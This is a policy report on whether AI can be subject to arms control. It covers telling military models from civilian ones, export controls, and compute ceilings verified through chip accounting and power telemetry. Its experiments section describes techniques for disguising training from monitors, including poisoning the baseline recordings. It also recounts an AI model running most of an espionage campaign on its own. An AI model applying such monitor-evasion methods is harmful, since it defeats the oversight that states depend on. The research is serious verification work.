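SALT II never formally took effect, so the six-month deadline for the tankers never applied. Neither side ratified the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both honoured its terms until 1986. The 1991 START treaty kept its approach to bombers and added exhibitions, at which each side showed the other's inspectors its aircraft and the differences between types. START also set out procedures for converting weapons so that they no longer counted toward its limits.

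By the time of the 2010 New START treaty, some of these differences were very small. To limit the B-1 bomber to conventional weapons, American technicians welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for cruise missile pylons and removed certain cable connectors from the weapons bays. Satellites could not detect these changes, so inspectors had to examine the aircraft up close.

Small changes are also easier to doubt. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversion of 41 American B-52H bombers and 56 submarine missile launchers. The United States maintained that it had followed the treaty. The two sides had far more access than in 1979 but still disagreed about whether the conversions were permanent. A mark is most convincing when removing it would take a lot of time and money, but such marks are usually also the most expensive to add.

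### Listing the item

The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, which has more than 40 members, works from lists of technical descriptions. In 2013 its members added an entry related to "intrusion software" because they were concerned about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and activists.

Under the definition, intrusion software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with this software, along with the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not control the software itself, partly because the owner of an infected phone might then have needed a licence to take the phone abroad.

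The description also fitted much defensive security work. A security researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing a short program that makes the target run outside instructions. Explaining the method to a software company in another country could then count as exporting controlled knowledge. Waiting for a licence would be risky, because attackers may already know about the flaw. Companies also test their own networks with tools much like those attackers use.

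In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the entry and received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. It withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. The export rules also had practical effects in 2015, when Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Japan, citing their complexity.

The members revised the text in December 2017. They narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which is closer to what a spyware operator does. They also exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The United States did not put its version into force until 2022.

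The main exemptions depend on why people share the knowledge, not on its technical content. The members began with a technical description, found that it covered defenders as well as attackers, and added exemptions based on purpose. Judging purpose is workable for an export licence, where an official can examine the particular seller and customer. It would be much harder for an outside monitor who could see only the code.

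Licensing officials can also make poor decisions about customers. In 2015 Italy granted the spyware company Hacking Team a broad licence to sell to dozens of countries, and revoked it only in 2016. The entry gave Italy the power to stop sales but did not ensure that Italy would use that power.

The episode is a clear example of a software rule that failed to separate uses, even though its drafters had no wish to restrict defenders. The rule failed because the same operations on a computer can serve an attack or a repair. The 2017 text resolved many of the complaints, so the episode doesn't show that nobody can write a rule for software. The entry also restricted only exports and had no inspectors, so it wasn't a disarmament measure.

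### What each device needs

A technology may suit one of these devices but not the others. The table lists what each device requires and where someone might look for it in AI, though some of these requirements may have no AI counterpart.

| Device | What it needs | Where to look in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a purpose | Outward signs that fit only some purposes, such as type and quantity | Records of what developers train a model to do, and for whom |
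| Declare and account | A quantity that inspectors can measure and that a cheat needs | Chips, electricity or computing operations |
| Reserve the dangerous step | A bottleneck on every route to the danger | A scarce input, such as advanced chips |
| Build in a mark | A physical feature that is costly to reverse | Hardware that can do one kind of work and not another |
| List the item | A description that fits few harmless things | A particular ability, or software made for one task |

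Several of these are difficult to apply to AI models because models can be copied. If a kilogram of plutonium leaves a store, the store holds a kilogram less. But a developer can copy a model's weights to another machine without changing the original, so an inspector who examined the original would find nothing missing.

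## Whether a military AI model can be told from a civilian one

An agreement on AI could limit at least four things: who uses a model and for what, how much computing power goes into training it, what it can do, or how states behave regardless of what software they run. Limiting use is the most direct option, because rivals usually worry more about targeting or hacking than about the model itself. It also depends most on distinguishability. If a treaty let companies use language models but banned armies from using them for certain tasks, someone would have to tell the two uses apart.

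A language model is an AI model that produces text, and the leading ones also write software and interpret images. Developers often call such general models "foundation models" because others build more specialised products on them.

### The four attributes of a language model

Vaynman and Volpe chose their four attributes with weapons in mind. The attributes are also easy to apply to a language model, but there three of them give a monitor almost no help.

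A model is a file of weights and has hardly any physical characteristics. The copy that drafts letters for a bank may be identical to the copy that summarises intelligence reports for an army. The computers that run it are large and give off a lot of heat, whether they serve the bank or the army.

Military and civilian models are also developed in mostly the same way. Developers first train a model on a very large, general collection of data, which is the expensive part. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, more specific set. A military model might differ from a civilian one only in its fine-tuning, or not at all, since users can also steer a model with written instructions and documents.

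Conversion can therefore be very fast. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest that adapting commercial AI for war could take hours instead of months. A language model may need no adaptation before military use.

Deployment gives a monitor more evidence of whether a model is military. Armies run sensitive software on classified networks, buy it under contract and connect it to sensors and weapons. But most of this evidence is inside buildings and records that a rival cannot see.

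Allied inspectors in German factories after the First World War could at least see what a general-purpose lathe was making that day. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and fraudulent emails at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". So it often makes little sense to ask whether a model itself is military, because that depends on how it is used.

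### Where a military purpose shows

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, is the most detailed attempt to apply distinguishability to AI. Hickey argues that distinguishability varies considerably over a model's life, so a single score for "AI" hides the stages at which military and civilian models might be told apart. The ratings in the table are Hickey's, and the last two columns give this report's inferences about what they mean for a monitor.

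| Stage | Distinguishability | What might show a military purpose | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: data | Low | Fine-tuning data, such as images of missile launchers | The developer |
| Inputs: algorithms | Very low | Almost nothing | The developer |
| Inputs: computing power | Low to medium | Military buyers or unusual chips | Chip suppliers and, for large sites, satellites |
| Capabilities | Falls as models become more general | Unusual skill in a narrow military field | Anyone who can test the model |
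| System: software | Medium | Users' requests and the tools they connect | The company that hosts the model |
| System: hardware | High | A weapon or sensor that the model controls | Foreign intelligence, in some cases |
| Deployment | Higher if military versions are specialised | Contracts, separate networks, military testing | The customer and its suppliers |

Fine-tuning data reveal more about a model's purpose than any other input does, since pre-training data are too general to help much. If a model has been tuned on satellite and sensor data to spot an adversary's missiles moving, its purpose is fairly clear. But a foreign monitor would have to see the fine-tuning data, which an army is likely to guard closely.

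Hickey considers computing power the most promising input to monitor, but it mainly shows that somebody is training or running a large model, not why. Hickey expected the type of chip to offer a further clue, because military equipment often needs durability more than speed and so uses older designs. That clue has probably become weaker, because a leading model needs much the same data-centre chips whether a bank or an army uses it.

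Military AI models become harder to tell from civilian ones as models improve. The software in a self-driving car can do little besides drive, but a model that is good at long-term planning can help with a company's strategy or a military campaign. Rivals are also unsure what each other's models can do. A missile has a known range, but people discover a model's abilities only by testing it, and armies test in secret.

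A model's military purpose is much easier to see when the model is part of a machine with physical limits. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. According to Hickey, Russia could accept a proposed deployment in 2009 because the system would have done little against Russian missiles, and this helped the United States show that it was worried about Iran. A general model might learn to predict the path of a longer-range missile, but the Aegis interceptor still could not reach it.

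Many military uses of AI, including planning, intelligence analysis, hacking and weapons research, can happen entirely on ordinary computers. Hickey expects research to be among the hardest cases, because general scientific ability is useful to almost everyone and states will resist limits on it.

For the last stage, Hickey proposes measuring how much civilian progress increases military strength. If civilian models improve by *x* percent and military capability improves by *y* percent as a result, the conversion rate is *y*/*x*. For example, if a 10% improvement in civilian models made an army 2% more capable, the rate would be 0.2. Hickey treats a rate near 1 as a sign of low distinguishability, but thought the rate was low in 2024 because models were too unreliable for many military tasks.

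The ratio is useful for judging how threatening a rival's civilian AI industry is, but less useful as a measure of distinguishability. Two activities can look exactly alike even if one adds little to the other. Civilian engines can also add a great deal to an army even though its tanks are easy to tell from cars. There is also no good way to measure military capability in percent.

AI may also help the monitor. Hickey notes that analysts have more satellite and sensor data than they can examine, and that models could combine it and pick out what matters. But the same models make false information easier to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

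### General models in military systems

Governments have already brought commercial models into military work. Hickey mentions products from Scale AI and Palantir that were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes proposals to use commercial models in intelligence and targeting, including one to use images from the generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. In November 2024 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude was running in a Top Secret environment, where the US nuclear security agency was using it to help evaluate risks.

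By 2026 such a model had reportedly been used in war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the American military used Claude in the attack, although President Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that runs Claude.

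One strike that day killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

These two statements are compatible only because they concern different things. Anthropic presumably knew who its customer was and roughly how the platform divided work between people and software. It could compare that arrangement with its policy without knowing what happened before a particular strike.

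The episode suggests that a rule about who may use a model is easier to check than a rule about what they may use it for, because contracts and payments leave traces outside a classified network, while records of targeting decisions stay inside it. If Claude's developer could not say what the model had done, a foreign inspector with less access would probably do worse. The military's logs might show what it did, but few governments would let a rival see how they choose targets.

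The public evidence about Claude's role is limited. Fortune repeats another newspaper's report and Stan repeats an interview, and neither establishes what the model contributed to any one attack. Speakers on Science Friday, an American radio programme, stressed that it was unclear whether AI was to blame for the school strike, and cited a New York Times report that US officials thought it unlikely. The reports are reasonable evidence that a commercial model ran inside a targeting system, but not that it caused or failed to prevent the deaths at Minab.

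A developer can see much more when customers use a model through its own service. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage against about thirty companies and government bodies. As Dodge and Hochberg recount, the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign by itself and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic could see the activity because it passed through the company's systems. Even so, roughly four of the group's intrusions succeeded.

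Developers of open-weight models cannot see how their models are used, because anyone can download a model and run it privately. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

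Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its developers published a paper on it. The case is good evidence that an army's researchers can adapt an open-weight model cheaply and without permission. It is weak evidence of how often armies do this in secret, and it does not establish that Chinese forces ever used the tool in operations.

Hickey had hoped that companies' own rules would keep civilian and military use somewhat separate, partly because every developer of leading models was then American. The Chinese company DeepSeek weakened this safeguard within a year by releasing a strong open-weight model in January 2025.

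### Whether an agreement is still possible

Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face insurmountable challenges. They argue that the conflict between detection and disclosure would remain even after uncertainty about what AI will be able to do had faded. Some people blame the difficulty on that uncertainty.

They still place AI in the dead zone in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and they consider attempts to control the technology itself "doomed to fail". They also reject an "IAEA for AI", because verifying limits on a foundation model would probably require a country to disclose the model's algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it.

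What they change is the object of the agreement. They worry that AI will make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, for example, so a crewless cargo ship fitted with missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship. They therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep AI-enabled weapons visibly different from civilian products. Its members might require military systems to

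- carry a digital watermark that identifies them as military;
- run on special chips or separate networks;
- give reasons for their decisions that people can follow and audit.

The proposal treats distinguishability partly as something governments can choose. Vaynman and Volpe now attribute the difference between missile silos and space launch pads to deliberate policy, although the policymakers had other aims. They also think companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments are large customers and firms fear exclusion from regulated markets. American chemical companies, for example, could have lost $600 million a year if left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

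The cartel would require a watermark on military systems but not on civilian ones, so a state could cheat by simply omitting it. The SALT II treaty avoided this weakness by counting any unmarked tanker of a bomber type as a bomber. Applying the same approach to AI would mean giving civilian models some feature that made them useless to an army, and nobody has shown how to do that with a general model.

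The mark could still be useful if inspectors could examine weapons. An unmarked model inside a missile would then be a violation whatever its owner said about it, much as a uranium mine run by a national government would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. The mark would do little to control models that analyse intelligence or plan operations on ordinary computers.

Vaynman and Volpe's proposal requires that no country can keep a secret lead for long and that cheating brings no large or decisive advantage. They assume that the leading powers will reach major advances at about the same time and that other governments will notice them. If either assumption fails, their reasoning implies that the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement.

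Khlaaf and colleagues propose a similar separation for different reasons. They argue that commercial models expose armies to attack, because an adversary can study the public version or tamper with its training data. They also object to models that were trained on civilians' personal data and could help select targets. Their remedy may be to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether. Armies that did so to protect themselves would also create a separate development pathway, much as the Soviet Union separated its missiles from its space rockets by putting the missiles in silos. But satellites can see silos, and a separate pathway for AI may not be so visible. The reported use of Claude in Maven also suggests that at least one army has moved toward commercial models.

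Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and skilled people. They want the United States to deny those inputs to China and its partners without negotiating. They say Claude wrote most of the article's section on the "category error" argument, after a conversation with one of them.

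The objection is convincing against a treaty that counts models as if they were missiles, but it has less force against a rule about a particular weapon. Dodge and Hochberg write that none of AI's main ingredients is "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet the export controls they recommend would require officials to track many of the same ingredients. They concede that current enforcement has gaps. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Withholding chips needs no cooperation from Beijing, but a government that could track them well enough to do so would already have much of the information it needed to count them.

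Their other main argument is that China would cheat on the treaty while American law would hold American companies to it. This would be a serious problem even if military models were easy to recognise, so it has little bearing on distinguishability.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about narrow agreements. They agree that states will not ban all military AI, and compare a rule of "No AI" to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But those states did make rules about submarines, aircraft and poison gas. Some of the rules failed because of how the weapons worked in war. Submarines, for example, were easy to define, but those that surfaced to warn merchant ships were vulnerable to even light guns.

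Lamberth and Scharre think states could prohibit some applications of AI if they defined the bans clearly and could verify compliance. They cite the ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and doesn't limit a laser's power. That ban has held so far, which is an encouraging precedent for a rule about purpose, but a laser's purpose is built in by its designer. A similar ban on models designed for targeting would cover a model that an army had fine-tuned for the job, but not a general model that it had simply licensed.

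Verification is the harder of Lamberth and Scharre's two conditions. An intelligent weapon may look just like an unintelligent one, and a government can install new software after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could fit devices that report every change, but then a routine update just before a conflict might look like a violation. Engineers could instead fix the permitted program in hardware. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until states solve this problem. They suggest limiting features that are visible and hard to change. States worried about drone swarms, for example, could ban all small armed drones instead of only the intelligent ones.

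Lamberth and Scharre therefore disagree with Vaynman and Volpe less than their conclusions suggest. Both pairs look for a difference in the weapon that uses the model, and neither expects a monitor to identify a military model by inspecting its software once. Lamberth and Scharre also consider limits on chips and on how states use AI systems.

### Civilian rules that need the same line

Rules for civilian AI often have to separate military from civilian use too, so that they can exclude military use. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. It excludes national defence. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law.

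Such an exemption reverses the incentive to deceive. A government cheating on an arms control agreement would call a military use civilian, whereas one that wanted to avoid its duties under the convention would have reason to call a civilian use military, or at least a matter of national security. For example, if the army and the police use the same facial recognition system, the government may be tempted to describe the whole project as defence.

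This kind of claim may be easier to challenge, because domestic courts, legislators and journalists can ask the government for reasons. But the exemption applies to activities, so when a company trains a general model, nobody can know which of its later uses the exemption will cover.

Export controls single out military use instead of exempting it. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann examines how these controls apply to AI. Governments can treat a model as software or as "technology", meaning technical information, and a different test applies to each. Controls generally cover software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, such as a weapon. They cover technology only if it is "required" for that item to reach the performance that the list describes.

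A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably meet one of these tests, but a general language model usually would not, because its developer designed it for almost any use. Open-weight models may also fall outside the controls, because the rules generally exempt software and information in the public domain. The controls therefore cover specialised military models more reliably than the general ones that armies have begun to use.

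"Catch-all" controls, which depend on the customer, partly fill this gap. They can cover an unlisted model if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. An official applying them must know who will use the model and why. The official can find this out for a sale with a contract, but not for a public download.

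Brockmann thinks training data can help officials classify a model. The more a developer selects, labels and structures the data, the more officials can infer about the intended use, and many arms manufacturers create their own data sets. Hickey found the same clue in fine-tuning data. A licensing authority can use it more easily than a foreign monitor can, because the law obliges the exporter to cooperate. But a transfer over the internet is much less visible than a crate at a port, and proving a violation may require a specialised forensic audit.

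Brockmann also points out that governments have not agreed which military uses of AI deserve the strictest controls. They could name some of these uses, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, or add sensitive products, such as facial recognition systems, to control lists. Either step would help exporters but would not determine what a customer does with a general model after buying it.

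In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models, Mythos and Fable, as export-controlled. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the letter left unclear whether the controls covered the models, their use or both. The department did not have to separate military users from civilian ones, but Anthropic withdrew both models from public release.

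## Limiting computing power instead of use

If monitors cannot tell a military model from a civilian one, a treaty can instead limit the computing power that both need. Developers train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, easy to count and available from only a few companies. States could therefore agree on a ceiling for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

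Nobody enforcing such a ceiling has to work out what a model is for. A run above it is a violation whether the developer wants a better chatbot or a better war planner. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 likewise treated an unauthorised uranium mine as a violation, whatever its purpose. Advanced chips may be a bottleneck for AI comparable to uranium for nuclear weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

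A ceiling on computing power also stops harmless work. A company that needed a very large run to design medicines would face the same ban as an army. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty with a low ceiling, because they fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But such an exemption makes the rule depend on purpose again, since somebody has to check that a run really is for self-driving cars.

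### A run of 10^26 operations

In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. It remained in effect until January 2025. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A run of that size then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

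This is about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer with 29,000 chips could finish in 100 days. With 10,000 chips the run would take about 290 days, and with 1,000 chips nearly eight years. A developer who wants to finish quickly therefore needs a very large site or several connected ones. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 29,000 would cost roughly $900 million.

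Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the example site would draw nearly 30 megawatts. They also estimate what an outsider could see at sites of several sizes, converting other chips to their equivalent in H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What the site resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Few other buildings of its size |
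| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or a concrete pad | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site of 29,000 chips should be easy to spot in satellite images if nobody tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches such images for data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, but there is good reason to expect this pattern, because larger data centres need more cooling equipment, which makes them easier to see from above.

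Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar load. The US government has identified 137 of them, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, so the example site would not stand out among them on electricity records alone.

Chip deliveries provide a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for about 34 sites like the one in the example, although these chips are probably scattered among many owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had used public sources to locate facilities holding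 only 15% of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government actively hid its chips, monitors could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. The example site is within that range.

Even a perfect count of buildings and chips would not show what the chips were doing. A site could use the same chips and much the same power supply to train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate a weapon.

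Counting chips doesn't remove the disclosure constraint either. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states may keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to include them in an inventory. An inspector there might learn about much more than AI training. A compute ceiling makes violations easier to define, but it doesn't make the technology that monitors must inspect any less widely used.

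### How to tell training from other work

Under a limit on training, monitors have to determine whether a computation is training rather than whether it is military. This is easier because training differs physically from running a finished model. Both involve passing text through the model, but in training the chips must also work backwards to calculate how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

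In a large run, thousands of chips also have to exchange results after every step. Power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, usually about once a second.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to use such information that they call "compute accounting". It has four steps:

1. Inspectors establish where the chips are, using a registry, visits and cameras.
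2. The operator keeps a log of what each chip does.
3. The monitor checks the log, for example by re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing the results.
4. The operator shows that the remaining chip time is too little for a banned run.

The example site has about 10.6 million chip-days in a year, and a run of 10^26 operations would use 27% of them. To rule out such a run, monitors would have to account for at least 73% of the year's chip time. If the ceiling were 10^25 operations, they would have to account for more than 97%. A lower ceiling therefore requires much more accurate records, which is also a problem at large plutonium plants.

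Re-running the declared work is a strong test, because a false log should produce the wrong results. But the monitor needs the model and its data to re-run the work. Scher and Thiergart therefore call for a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model or data, unless cryptographic proofs can provide the same assurance.

Monitors could also use devices on the cables to record the data that chips exchange, then compare it with the declared work. Or the parties could make large-scale training impractical by restricting the connections. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry text answers, which are small, but not the constant exchange of updates that training requires. As with the bomber rules in SALT II, the visible difference limits what the machine can do. Inspectors would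 have to keep checking that nobody had added a faster cable.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such methods into six "layers", each meant to verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warn that a party could probably evade the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though they may fail if a government chooses loyal staff.

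Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are similarly hopeful about data centres, where they think states could verify rules on AI within a few years with a serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A model's military purpose is easiest to recognise inside a weapon, but the weapon's owner will not want a rival to examine the software.

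### Experiments on hidden training

Researchers published several tests of workload classification in 2026. All of them included operators who tried to disguise training.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a detector to recognise which runs were AI training. They then spent five rounds alternately inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. In the last round, the evader could study the previous detector's inner workings. One disguise placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurements, so that neither contained much of it.

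Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. The operator's software could falsify the chip's own counters, unless the hardware prevented it, but not the probe's readings. They tested 17 AI models, 25 other kinds of work and four disguises.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. Their method looks for the regular pulse in power use that training produces and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated power readings.

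Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. The monitor therefore doesn't have to anticipate each way of disguising prohibited work. Kimpson tested the detector on one H200 GPU with a small model.

| Study | Undisguised work | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
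| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | Added rule tuned to produce none in the recordings used to set it |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute periods of training | At least 87% detection over a day | 1% for five-minute periods; 0.1% over a day |
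| Kimpson | 100% of training periods | At least 99.9% of training periods | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect hides brief updates among long stretches of ordinary answers. It also uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources because it changes only a small set of extra weights. It is a more serious problem for a rule on modifying existing models than for a ceiling on the largest runs, because a developer could not easily train a leading model from scratch this way. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips together, a setup closer to what a large run requires.

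Disguising a training run also slows it, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. To evade the facility meter, the operator had to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which in small-scale tests raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held for a large run, the 100-day example would take 190 to 370 days. The monitor would have much longer to detect the run, and the operator would lose much of the advantage of cheating.

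The false-alarm rates are harder to judge. The figure of one alarm in 8.8 hours is for a single chip. If each of the 29,000 chips in the example produced false alarms at that rate, the site would generate about 3,300 an hour. A sensible monitor would ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, which a large training run should cause. But a new version of a permitted program might also set off thousands, because every chip would start to behave differently from the recordings.

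Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the monitor's reliance on recordings of permitted work from the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely. It raised no alarms on permitted work, so the monitor would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

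Other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the facility meter, and a big enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the pulse. Power readings also reveal the type of work much better than the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers found that power data alone only weakly limit how much hidden computation a site could have done, although re-running the declared work tightens that limit considerably.

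Together the experiments are good evidence that training has a physical signature and that hiding it takes substantial resources. They are much weaker evidence that a monitor could rely on that signature to detect training by a government. The experiments did not include measurements of a real data centre with thousands of chips, and a state would have more time and money than the researchers did to find ways of hiding training.

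### Why a fixed ceiling wears out

States would limit training compute because they worry about what models can do, so the ceiling is useful only to the extent that compute predicts ability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, as developers find better algorithms. The table shows how many chips it would take to match the example run's result in 100 days, assuming that chips get no faster.

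| Years later | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 2,900 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 290 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 29 | Less than 1 |

The right-hand column is hard to believe as a steady rate. But even at the slowest rate, the site falls below 10,000 chips after one year. Satellites become unreliable at detecting sites of about that size.

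The parties could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would then have to monitor more sites, including many that look like ordinary buildings, and restrict more civilian work. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better algorithms and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Still, monitors would have to judge what scientists were working on, which is much harder than counting chips. The 1946 nuclear plan was meant to avoid that kind of inspection.

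Models from 2025 already show that compute and ability are only loosely connected. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were close to the leading models of the time, but used 20 to 25 times less compute than the American reporting threshold.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this extra computing can roughly substitute for training compute on hard reasoning tasks. A developer could therefore stay under the ceiling and make up some of the difference when running the model. If that took a great many chips, they would probably be in large sites that monitors already watched. But the rule would then have to cover running models as well as training them,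 so monitors could no longer treat everything except training as permitted.

A limit on running models would also be much harder to enforce. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Because weights are easy to copy, no inspector could be sure that a state had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett therefore wants controls in place before anyone trains such a model.

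The chips for a run also do not have to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart worry that a large run could be split among sites with as few as 5,000 chips each. Six such sites could carry out the example run if the connections were good enough, and each would draw only about 5 megawatts. Internet companies could look for the traffic between the sites, but Barnett thinks a competent adversary might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, though this works better for future chips than for those already sold.

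Finally, a small model can be dangerous while staying far below the ceiling. Developers can give a small model much of a large one's ability by training it on the large model's written reasoning, a technique called distillation. Unless the treaty also counts the large model's compute, the small one will look harmless. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by separately limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. But a system that only steers a drone towards a target may need far less compute than that. A ceiling on large runs therefore does little to restrict many of the weapons that worried Vaynman and Volpe.

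This makes a compute ceiling better suited to slowing the development of the most capable general models than to controlling military AI. It would probably work best early, while such models still need sites that are hard to hide.

### Where proposals draw the line

The mildest rules only require a declaration. The 2023 American order asked developers to report large runs and describe their safety practices, but did not forbid any runs. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission and meet extra safety requirements. A declaration threshold can be fairly low without doing much harm, because a developer who crosses it mainly has to do paperwork.

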